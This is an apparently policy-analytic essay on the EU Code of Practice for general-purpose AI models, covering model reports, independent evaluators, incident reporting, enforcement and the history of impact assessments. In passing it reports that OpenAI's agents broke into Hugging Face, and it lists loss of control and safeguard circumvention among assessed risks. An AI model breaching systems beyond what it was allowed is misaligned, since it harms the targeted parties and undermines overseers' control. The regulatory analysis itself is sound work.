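- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the risk analysis and every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
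- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers
- developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new training method that makes powerful models cheaper

The random samples can help readers spot a misleading score. If Heron had failed the attacks on the well-defended network because the simulation kept crashing, a reader might notice this in the samples but could not tell from the score. The company also has to compare the risk with and without its safeguards. For Heron, that is 1.6 extra attacks a year with them and 40 without.

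The conditions also help show when a company must update its report. Heron's company might write that its reasoning fails if someone publishes a reliable way around its filters. If that happens three months after release, the company can't easily argue that nothing important has changed, and has to update the report. Even if none of the conditions is met, a signatory must send an update on its most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or the signatory will release a better one in less than a month.

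The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The company then immediately sends a shorter version with its reasons for going ahead. Under this rule, people could be using Heron for three weeks before the Office saw the test results.

### Independent evaluators

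A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to doing its own tests. The evaluators must have enough time, information and computing power, and access to a version of the model with few safeguards. They must not depend on the signatory for money or take instructions from it about their conclusions.

One of the two exceptions applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic, since few organisations can test for biological weapons risks, but the company decides how much weight to give the uncertainty.

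The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already understands well. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks for the risk in question, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of any other reason it would be more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of Heron would probably qualify. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on such a model, and the model needs no six-monthly updates if it qualifies for every risk.

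The comparison is only as reliable as the older model's assessment. A company can use a model as the reference if it has been through the full process or was already on the market when the Code appeared. A model that predates the Code may never have been assessed by its standards, but the company can't use it as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, the company must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning steps the model writes out before answering. The company may not take action against evaluators who follow its rules on security and disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Canada's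 peer reviewers, by contrast, have to keep the process confidential.

### Responsibility inside the company

Under the eighth commitment, a signatory has to divide four jobs among different levels of the company. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that they presume to be sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages its risks.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
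- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run research or products.
- An internal audit team checks whether all this works, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

This arrangement is meant to ensure that the people who want to release a model aren't the only ones judging its dangers. At Heron's company, the head of products would be responsible for the hacking risk, and the chief risk officer would examine the claim that the filters stop 96 percent of attempts. But the chief risk officer doesn't have to be given the power to block the release, so the effect of this separation depends on whether senior managers listen.

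The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Companies evidently found this part of the Code hard to interpret. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report concentrates on the division of the four jobs, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It uses a legal analysis of the Code's wording and purpose, together with best practice from other safety-critical industries, to set out priorities and a detailed checklist. A checklist makes an organisation chart easier to verify, but a company can complete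 one without giving its risk officer any real influence.

### Reporting incidents and publishing results

If a model contributes to serious harm, or the company has good reason to suspect that it did, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
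| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. The company has more time to report a death than a security breach. A breach may still be spreading, and it often takes longer to establish what a chatbot had to do with someone's death. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Each report covers what happened, who was harmed, and what the company has done in response, and the final one includes an analysis of the causes.

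If a criminal used Heron to shut down a hospital's network, the company would have to report it to the AI Office within two or five days, depending on the damage. It would also have to check whether its estimate of 1.6 extra attacks a year was still accurate. In a real case, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

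The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Some secrecy makes sense, because a full account of how testers got past Heron's filters would show criminals how to do the same. But the condition lets a company argue that publication isn't necessary at all, whereas large online platforms have to publish their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act.

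### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In March 2026, an official at the Office said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

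Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That is half the maximum percentage under the Digital Services Act. A regulation in force since 10 August governs how the Commission tests models, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

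The European Commission still prefers dialogue and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue falls short. Within weeks, it used its power to request information, after AI models from several companies were involved in hacking incidents.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

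The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, one set about safety and the other about copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq both give that figure for the copyright set alone, but the Commission's own statements show that it is the total. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas", as quoted in Italian by TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

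The safety questions closely follow the Code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. She said the Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work because the models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes a lot of expertise and time.

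These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine. If the information isn't enough, the Commission can test the model itself.

Asked about industry warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity, Virkkunen said that they could be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Under the Code, however, a company may release a model with dangerous abilities if it can show that, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk is acceptable.

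To contest a company's answer, the AI Office needs its own evidence. In the Temu case, the Commission could have chargers tested in a laboratory. Checking whether Heron's filters stop 96 percent of attempts would require skilled testers, secure computers and weeks of work. About 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In September 2026 the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

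## Which steps carried over, and how the borrowing can be shown

All six cases have someone who studies a system, a point at which the study falls due, and a document at the end. A closer comparison needs a list of the parts that make up an impact assessment. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Assembling Accountability*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, drew up such a list from environmental, fiscal, human-rights, data-protection and privacy assessments. It has ten components:

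- the source of legitimacy, usually a law
- the actor, who gives an account, and the forum, which judges it
- the event that triggers the assessment
- the time frame
- public access to the documents
- public consultation
- the method
- the assessors
- the impacts they measure
- the harms people suffer, and redress for them

The table below compares the cases on the components where they differ most. The row for the Code of Practice also covers Article 55 of the AI Act.

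| Case | Who assesses | Trigger | Who reviews it | Who sees it | Whom the assessor must consult | Redress or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now's proposal | Public agency | Plan to adopt a system, then a regular schedule | Outside researchers | Everyone | Affected communities, then the public | Complaint to an oversight body, then a court |
| Canada's directive | Department | Design of a system, and again before use | Experts the department picks, from Level II | Everyone | The department's lawyers | Challenge to a decision in one's own case |
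| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Deployer | First use of a listed high-risk system | Nobody | National authority; the public sees some summaries | Nobody | Deployer's own complaints process |
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Every year, and before critical new features | Auditor the platform pays | Everyone, except for confidential parts | Nobody | Fines from the Commission |
| Developers' frameworks | Developer | New or more capable model | Company executives, and sometimes outsiders | Everyone sees the policy and edited reports | Nobody | Penalties under some state laws |
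| EU Code of Practice | Provider | Release, with lighter tests during training | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office; the public sees some summaries | Nobody | Commission orders and fines |

Moss and colleagues built their list from impact assessments, so an instrument from another tradition will look incomplete when measured against it, even if it does its own job well. The word "nobody" in the table is a criticism only if consulting someone would have improved the result.

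### Steps that recur

Five of the six cases call for an assessment before a system goes into use. The Digital Services Act does so only for new features, because the platforms were already running when it took effect. Moss and colleagues point out that an assessor who starts too early has to guess at features the designers haven't settled, while one who assesses only once misses later changes. Canada's departments fill in their questionnaire twice. Under the Code, companies run light tests during training and a full assessment before release. A powerful model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so assessment needs to start earlier than it would for a welfare office's system.

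The trigger also determines who can avoid an assessment. According to Moss and colleagues, broad exemptions encourage organisations to arrange their activities to qualify for them. Canada's Department of National Defence, for example, decided it didn't need an assessment for software meant to support diversity in hiring, because the software didn't make the final decision on a candidate. Yet the directive also covers software that only helps an official decide. The AI Act's compute threshold leaves less room for such arguments, since a company can count the operations it used in training.

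Canada's directive, the developers' frameworks and the Code sort systems into levels and attach safeguards to each level. AI Now's proposal had no levels, so every system that met an agency's definition would have gone through the same steps.

Most of the cases also require a new review after a set time or a significant change. The older assessments vary more on this. Moss and colleagues note that cities seldom revisit a fiscal impact assessment, which estimates a building project's cost to the city, after they approve the project. Software changes more than a building does, and a model's users may discover abilities that its developer missed.

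Finally, the assessor always writes for someone else, but the reader has changed from the Canadian public to the AI Office. The public in Canada can read an assessment but can't demand changes to the system. The AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk, but the public may never see the report that describes it.

### Comment, challenge and publication

Only under AI Now's proposal could outsiders comment on an assessment before the system went into use and then contest the assessment itself. These rights are missing from the later cases for different reasons. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act would have given equality bodies and others six weeks to respond to a deployer's assessment, but negotiators removed that provision. The developers' frameworks never had a comment period, so the step can be called "lost" there only if the frameworks descend from an assessment that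 included it.

Moss and colleagues treat public access as a precondition for consultation, since people can't comment usefully on a document they haven't seen. Secrecy also makes an assessment hard to challenge.

Some of this is justified, because few members of the public can judge a test of whether a model helps with virology, and publishing the details could help an attacker. But a company also has to decide how many extra cyberattacks or deaths are acceptable, and expertise in virology doesn't settle that. Moss and colleagues say an assessment has to establish which levels of an impact are acceptable and to whom. Under the Code, a company can answer both questions without asking anyone who would bear the risk.

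Public comment would not guarantee a better answer. Commenting takes time that the people most at risk may not have, and officials can ignore the comments. Moss and colleagues found that the rules on privacy and data-protection assessments require consultation but give it no purpose beyond notifying people. Watkins and colleagues likewise distinguish public participation from accountability to the public.

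Outside review, which AI Now also demanded, has carried over better. AI Now proposed that outside researchers start only after deployment, whereas evaluators under the Code normally start before release and get a version of the model with few safeguards. They may therefore see more of a chatbot than the researchers would have seen of a welfare system. However, the evaluators are specialists in dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to invite the people a model might harm to take part.

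### When the assessor doesn't know the answer

Canada's questionnaire and the Code treat missing information in opposite ways. On the questionnaire, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question about risk picks the lowest score, which makes the system look safer.

The Code endorses the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger. A company has to treat gaps in its data, tests or outside evaluation as reasons for more caution.

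A department that lacks an answer to an important question gets no points for it and may drop below the level at which it needs an outside reviewer. A company that lacks an answer has to widen its safety margin and may have to delay its product. The size of the possible harm better explains this difference than cost does. A wrongly refused benefit is serious for one family, but officials can often put it right, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. Cost alone would suggest the reverse arrangement, because a false alarm costs the company far more than the department, which would only have to hire a reviewer.

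The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Canada's "unsure" option softens its rule for some important questions and the Code doesn't specify how much wider the margin must be. A company could acknowledge its uncertainty, add one percentage point to the margin and go ahead.

### Self-assessment and outside evaluators

In all six cases, the body that wants to build or use the system also assesses it. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that this is unavoidable with private companies because only the people who create a system have the expertise and information needed to assess it. A law that requires an assessment must therefore leave companies some discretion, and it won't work without their cooperation. Selbst expects their desire to avoid liability and make a profit to shape how they use that discretion.

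In Selbst's view, an impact assessment has two aims. The first is to make a system's creators think about possible harm while they can still change the design, though he thinks company incentives will make this difficult in the short term. The second is to record what the creators decided and why, so that regulators can write better rules. This can work even if many companies comply imperfectly, and over time keeping records may make the industry more willing to answer for its decisions.

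Selbst was writing about uses such as hiring, lending and medicine, but much of his argument applies to the most capable models. He considers impact assessments most useful when three conditions hold:

- The effects on society are unknown and hard to measure.
- The people who could estimate them have too little incentive to do so.
- The public has no other way to get the information.

The effects of an unreleased model are hard to measure, and the public can't examine the model. Developers have some incentive to test it, as their voluntary frameworks show, but less incentive to publish a result that would delay a launch.

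Selbst doubts that outside evaluators solve the problem. Professional assessors are likely to depend financially on the industry they assess, and a reputation for being friendly to companies brings them business. Moss and colleagues share this worry and suggest funding assessors in other ways, for instance by pooling resources.

Experience with online platforms suggests that the worry is justified but not decisive. FTI Consulting found fault with Pornhub two years in a row even though Pornhub was paying it. But the Digital Services Act requires the audit and makes the result public, and a regulator can impose fines. Without those conditions, a critical auditor could lose the client and achieve nothing. Under the Code, evaluators may not depend on the company for money, which deals with Selbst's objection directly, but they still need the company to give them the right version of the model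 and enough time with it.

Even well-funded evaluators with full access may disagree. Moss and colleagues discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Statisticians audited whether its predictions were equally accurate across groups. Two ethicists assumed that a high score would mostly lead to help for the family. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the families, found that some avoided asking for help because another contact with the agency might raise their score. The three accounts differed so much that a reader could think they described different systems, and no outside body had the authority to reconcile them.

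AI developers may face similar disagreements. If one evaluator thinks a model would help a criminal attack a hospital and another thinks it wouldn't, the company decides first and the AI Office can step in later. Using outside evaluators is a reasonable response to the fear that a company will measure badly or hide what it finds, but those evaluators don't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

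### How to tell borrowing from resemblance

If two assessments share a step, there are three possible explanations:

- **Documented borrowing:** the designers of the later assessment took the step from the earlier one, as a citation, a passage of legal text or a shared drafter shows.
- **Common ancestor:** both groups of designers took it from something older.
- **Independent convergence:** they had similar problems and found the same solution separately.

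Resemblance alone can't show that the steps were borrowed. The ten components are so general that they also fit a fire inspection, which has an inspector, a trigger, a report and consequences, and nobody would trace fire inspections to environmental law. There is also good reason to expect lawmakers to arrive at similar steps independently. As Moss and colleagues point out, an impact assessment lets lawmakers assign responsibility for harm without writing the science into law. That is attractive whenever a technology changes faster than legislation can.

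Shared features are better evidence of borrowing when they are unusual. A typical environmental statement compares a project with alternatives, including doing nothing. Canada's questionnaire asks whether the department considered doing the work without automation, and the Dutch assessment asks whether something less harmful would do. The Code's assessment focuses on the model the company wants to release and does not compare it with other ways of meeting the same need.

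The developers compare the risk with and without their model, which resembles the environmental method, but their baseline includes competitors' models. The more dangerous those models are, the less harm the new one seems to add. Moss and colleagues warn that comparisons with an imagined alternative can make it harder to argue against a project. The problem is worse for AI developers because each release changes the baseline for the next.

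### The documentary trail

Reisman and colleagues named the older assessments that AI Now's proposal drew on. The evidence that Canada borrowed from AI Now is weaker. Moss and colleagues write that Canada's requirements "reflect aspects of AI Now's proposal", but this describes a likeness without establishing its source. Canada could have borrowed the name, given the dates. By 7 August 2018, about six months after AI Now's early version, Michael Karlin had published an article about the government's "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" with "Take Two" in its title. Canada's scoring, however, has no counterpart in AI Now's proposal.

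Mantelero traces the EU's fundamental-rights assessment to privacy, data-protection and human-rights assessments, so it shares origins with AI Now's proposal. Parliament added it to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had a different background. Moss and colleagues thought the original draft had more in common with industrial safety rules than with impact assessment, partly because it gave the public so few opportunities to contest a system.

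The legal texts link the Digital Services Act to the rules on general-purpose models. The preamble to the AI Act repeats much of the Digital Services Act's list of platform risks, and the Code takes its types of risk from the AI Act. This borrowing is documented, but it is from platform law rather than from algorithmic impact assessments.

The best place to look for borrowing in the developers' frameworks is the research that came just before them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for highly capable models that could endanger public safety. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, choose safeguards to match the risk, and repeat the assessment if they later learned something important. These steps resemble AI Now's, except for matching safeguards to risk.

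The resemblance probably didn't come from direct borrowing. In their abstract and executive summary, Anderljung and colleagues write about risk assessments and never mention impact assessments. They were keeping track of the EU's legislation, since they explain in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the term in the AI Act. None of the 24 authors had worked on the AI Now report or the Data & Society report.

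The two groups of researchers knew of each other's work to some extent. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Gillian Hadfield, three of the 24, had also co-written a 2020 paper on how to verify AI developers' claims, which Moss and colleagues list in their bibliography. This citation shows that people who studied impact assessments were reading AI safety researchers, but it isn't evidence of influence in the other direction.

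The links from the 2023 paper to the later safety assessments are stronger. Staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is thanked in the acknowledgements for his input. All three companies published frameworks within the following year. Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the paper, later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.

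### Biosafety, safety cases and ISO 31000

Three methods from outside the world of impact assessment have a claim to be ancestors of the frameworks and the Code.

Biosafety levels are the clearest source for Anthropic's first policy, which the company loosely modelled on them. They explain the policy's numbered levels but not the published risk reports or the outside testing.

Influences from nuclear power and aviation appear later in the record. Anthropic based its October 2024 revision partly on safety cases, a method from engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two proposals from 2025 that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to the most capable AI models. These influences came too late to explain the 2023 frameworks. SaferAI's low grades also suggest that the companies had copied little from the industries it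 used for comparison.

ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation, is the strongest candidate for the Code. Ziosi and colleagues use its stages to organise their paper, and the main commitments of the Code follow nearly the same order:

| Stage of risk management | Corresponding part of the Code |
|---|---|
| Planning: set the scope and the criteria | Safety and Security Framework |
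| Identification | Risk identification |
| Analysis | Risk analysis |
| Evaluation: decide whether the risk is acceptable | Risk acceptance |
| Mitigation | Safety and security mitigations |

The match in names and order is much closer than anything the Code shares with AI Now's five steps. There is also a shared drafter, Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment. The arrangements for responsibility inside a company also suggest borrowing, because they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's report on them.

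The developers' own frameworks fit this history less well. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the safety practices emerging for the most capable models often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. The Code may therefore have brought company practice closer to the standard.

ISO 31000 also has a different focus from an impact assessment. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, a definition that covers opportunities as well as dangers, whereas an impact assessment examines what a project may do to other people. Ziosi and colleagues partly close this gap by using ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm.

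However, a background in risk management doesn't explain the missing public comment. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards include communication and consultation, though they leave both out of their own paper to keep its scope manageable. The Code's drafters could have required consultation without departing from the standard, but they made it optional.

### Sorting the shared steps

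This table gives the most likely explanation for each step that the earlier assessments of automated decisions share with the later assessments of models:

| Shared step | Most likely explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Independent convergence | AI Now followed environmental law, while the AI Act follows product-safety law |
| Levels with matching safeguards | Independent convergence | Canada uses a points score, while Anthropic started from biosafety levels |
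| Renewal after changes | Independent convergence | Software and models keep changing after release |
| Report to an authority | Common ancestor | Article 27 and the Code both belong to the AI Act's system of supervision |
| Rating of likelihood and severity | Common ancestor | Mantelero's model and the Code both use the standard terms of risk management |
| Outside review | Independent convergence | The reports by AI Now and by Anderljung and colleagues have no authors in common |

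No step in the table is a documented borrowing. The clearest documented borrowing is the list of risks that passed from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act, but that list began with platforms rather than with automated decisions by governments.

Outside review is the least certain entry. AI Now wanted it so that agencies would have to answer to the public, and Anderljung and colleagues hoped that it would "foster accountability to the public interest". By 2023 many people concerned with AI had called for independent audits, so an author could easily have picked up the idea without remembering where. The drafters of the frameworks and the Code are still available to ask, and testimony from one could change this entry.

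## How the harms under assessment changed

A benefits office and an AI company can follow similar steps when they assess a system and still be looking for very different harms. The office wants to know whether its software will wrongly refuse or delay a family's payments. The company wants to know whether its model could help someone start an epidemic. Between AI Now's proposal in 2018 and the Code of Practice in 2025, the typical harm under assessment changed on four points:

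| | Automated decision systems | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Identifiable people | Whole populations |
| Evidence | Harms on record | Events without precedent |
| What the assessor examines | The system's setting | The model's abilities |
| Kind of harm | Unfair treatment | Mass casualties and loss of control |

When the people a system affects can be identified, they can take part in assessing it. The Houston teachers knew their scores and sued over them, and a welfare office can find out whom its software affects and talk to them. Nobody can identify the victims of a future epidemic, and a model that makes one slightly more likely raises everyone's risk a little without producing a decision that any individual could appeal.

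The older harms also left records, and Reisman and colleagues could draw on lawsuits, news reports and police statistics. Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so developers assess that risk with tests, expert opinion and arguments about what might happen. The change is less complete for hacking, which already has a record. Criminals were holding hospitals' data to ransom long before chatbots, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

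Canada's questionnaire asks what kind of decision a system supports and whether its effects are reversible. The developer of a general-purpose model can't answer such questions, because one customer may use the model to write birthday cards and another to rank job applicants. But the developer can test the model's abilities, such as hacking, before anyone has used it. The Code's drafters made clear in December 2024 that an ability is not in itself a risk.

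To show that software treats one group unfairly, an assessor compares that group with another, and the organisation may be able to justify the difference. A developer can recognise the harm of an epidemic without comparing groups, and a bias test would not flag a weapon that killed people of every ethnic group at the same rate.

Large-scale discrimination belongs in both columns of the table because it is unfair treatment, and one biased model used in thousands of products could affect whole populations. The Code's drafters spent eight months deciding where to put it.

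### Six risks, then five, then four

| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | One of the six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | One of the five |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | An example in a second list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | An example to consider when looking for other risks |

The European Commission (2024) published the first draft on 14 November, after a consultation that drew 427 submissions. In the European Commission's text, signatories would have treated six risks as systemic:

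- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Discrimination had its own entry, but the drafters described it in a single line. Signatories could choose to add other risks, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The drafters asked for advice on how to decide whether a risk is systemic and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

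The list of risks already had two tiers in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the European Commission (2025) dates to 19 December. Some accounts date the change to the third draft. Signatories had to assess five "selected" risks and consider a list of "additional" ones when looking for other risks. Automated AI research was now part of the loss-of-control entry, which had been renamed "loss of human oversight". Discrimination was still one of the selected risks.

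The entry on illegal discrimination had also grown. Examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems, which could discriminate illegally against large numbers of people, and a model that passes its discriminatory patterns on to many products. The drafters excluded deliberate misuse and lawful speech. The entry resembles AI Now's concern in 2018, and no other version of the Code came closer to putting that concern on the compulsory list.

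In the same draft, the European Commission explained how the drafters had chosen the risks. Some criteria came from the legal definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm: whether it would spread quickly, set off further harms or be irreversible, and whether a few people or events could cause a great deal of it. The rest were practical, covering whether major international reports recognised the risk and whether a company could assess it. Discrimination is well recognised internationally, but it fits the criteria on speed and on harm caused by a few people poorly, since biased software does its damage over thousands of ordinary decisions.

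After receiving 336 responses to the second draft, the drafters dropped the practical criteria and kept those about the nature of the harm, explaining that the practical ones might change or depend on a company's circumstances. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the upper tier to the four risks that are in the final text. Discrimination became one of an appendix's examples of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression and the two kinds of abusive imagery.

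A signatory had to assess a risk from this second list if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The company judged whether both conditions were met. Critics called the list optional, though the drafters didn't use that word and it isn't quite accurate.

This change meant that signatories had to define risk tiers only for the four selected risks, with at least one tier for each marking an unacceptable level. They did not have to state what level of discrimination would be unacceptable.

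The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the four risks, now called "specified", and strengthened the search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they chose the risks they did. Civil-society groups thus got a firmer duty on companies to look for such risks, but companies can still conclude that discrimination does not meet the legal definition of systemic risk and stop assessing it.

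### The argument over Article 3(65)

The main objections came in March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025) starts from the text of the AI Act. Article 3(65) lists negative effects on fundamental rights among what can make a risk systemic, and recital 110 mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. CDT (2025) also published a joint letter from civil-society groups, who complained that fundamental rights would now serve only as information and no longer as a starting point for companies' investigations.

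CDT argues that the drafters added a hurdle by asking whether each risk came from the abilities that make a model advanced, when the rules already apply only to the most advanced models. In CDT's view, the scale on which people use a model matters as much, because an old problem gets worse when thousands of products share it.

CDT also points to two inconsistencies. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company may have to report a harm it was never obliged to look for. And the Commission can set its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, so it would be odd for it to accept a Code that neglects them too.

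Not all of CDT's points hold. It writes that the third draft omits environmental risks altogether, but the draft's second list includes them.

The drafters gave two reasons for the change. They wanted the upper tier to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the risks they had moved to be serious, but better dealt with by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems. Presumably, they reasoned that a model discriminates against benefit claimants only once someone uses it in a benefits office, and that the office knows its claimants far better than the model's developer does.

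The drafters have the better case on the wording of the Act, because the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities applies to fundamental rights too. Recital 110 can help a court interpret that condition but can't remove it. But lawmakers listed discrimination among their examples, so they must have expected some discrimination to qualify.

CDT's evidence is a bigger problem for the drafters than its legal argument. CDT cites research that found larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If that is true of the newest models, this kind of discrimination grows with capability and may well be "specific" in the legal sense. A company would have to test its model to find out, but under the third draft it could decide that the risk was not specific and so never run the test.

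According to the opening of the European Commission's third draft, each commitment had to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for its purpose. The Dutch assessment applies nearly the same test to algorithms that infringe people's rights. The drafters legitimately used the test to protect companies from excessive rules, but nothing in the Code requires a company to apply it to its model's effects on people.

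The Code does not settle what Article 3(65) means. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, and that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines. The Commission or a court could still decide that discrimination by a particular model is a systemic risk.

### A triage assistant in a benefits office

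The drafters' second reason, that other laws are better suited to these harms, can be tested with an example. Suppose a city in the EU buys an assistant that reads applications for emergency payments and sorts them into urgent and ordinary piles. A software firm built it on one of the most capable models. Applicants from one ethnic minority tend to describe their situation in a way the model rates as less urgent, so more of them end up in the ordinary pile and wait six weeks instead of two. Officials decide whether to approve or refuse each application.

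The model's developer has the first chance to notice discrimination, before release. If it signed the Code, it has to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but it may decide that older models have the same problem and investigate no further. Even a developer that tests for bias will probably not think to test emergency payments. Its firmest duty is to tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model contributed to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

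The software firm is the provider of the AI system. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is entitled to benefits, so the firm probably has to assess risks to fundamental rights before it sells the assistant. The firm is the first to judge whether the exemption for narrow procedural tasks applies. It might claim the exemption because the assistant only sorts a queue, but estimating how needy each applicant is looks a lot like profiling, which is never exempt.

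CDT doubts that the firm's duty would catch the problem. Article 9 covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and CDT argues that redesigning the assistant wouldn't change the underlying model. That seems too pessimistic, because the firm could have the assistant sort claims by rent arrears and income instead of by the applicant's prose, warn the office about the problem, or buy a different model.

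CDT's argument about information is stronger. Under the third draft, the developer had to document how it looked for biases in its training data, but it did not have to share this with firms that build on the model, so those firms would have to find any biases themselves.

The benefits office is the deployer. As a public body, it must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before it first uses the assistant, and the assessment must name the groups at risk. The office is best placed to find the harm because it can compare waiting times, but Article 27 doesn't specifically require it to do so.

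After the Digital Omnibus, the firm and the office have no such duties until December 2027, and an office that installs the assistant earlier may be able to wait until 2030. In the meantime the main protection is EU equality law, which has long forbidden ethnic discrimination in social protection, whether or not anyone intended it. A claimant can sue under it, but she knows only how long she waited herself, and she would have no reason to suspect discrimination unless she learned how long other people waited.

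The other laws the drafters mentioned add little here. The Digital Services Act doesn't apply to a benefits office. The Digital Markets Act regulates competition and, as CDT notes, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

The drafters were therefore right that others are better placed to look for this harm, and that the law mostly requires them to. But they were writing before the postponement, which didn't change the start date of developers' duties for the most capable models. A simple remedy would be to require developers to run standard bias tests and give the results to the firms that build on their models, which could be done without classifying discrimination as a systemic risk.

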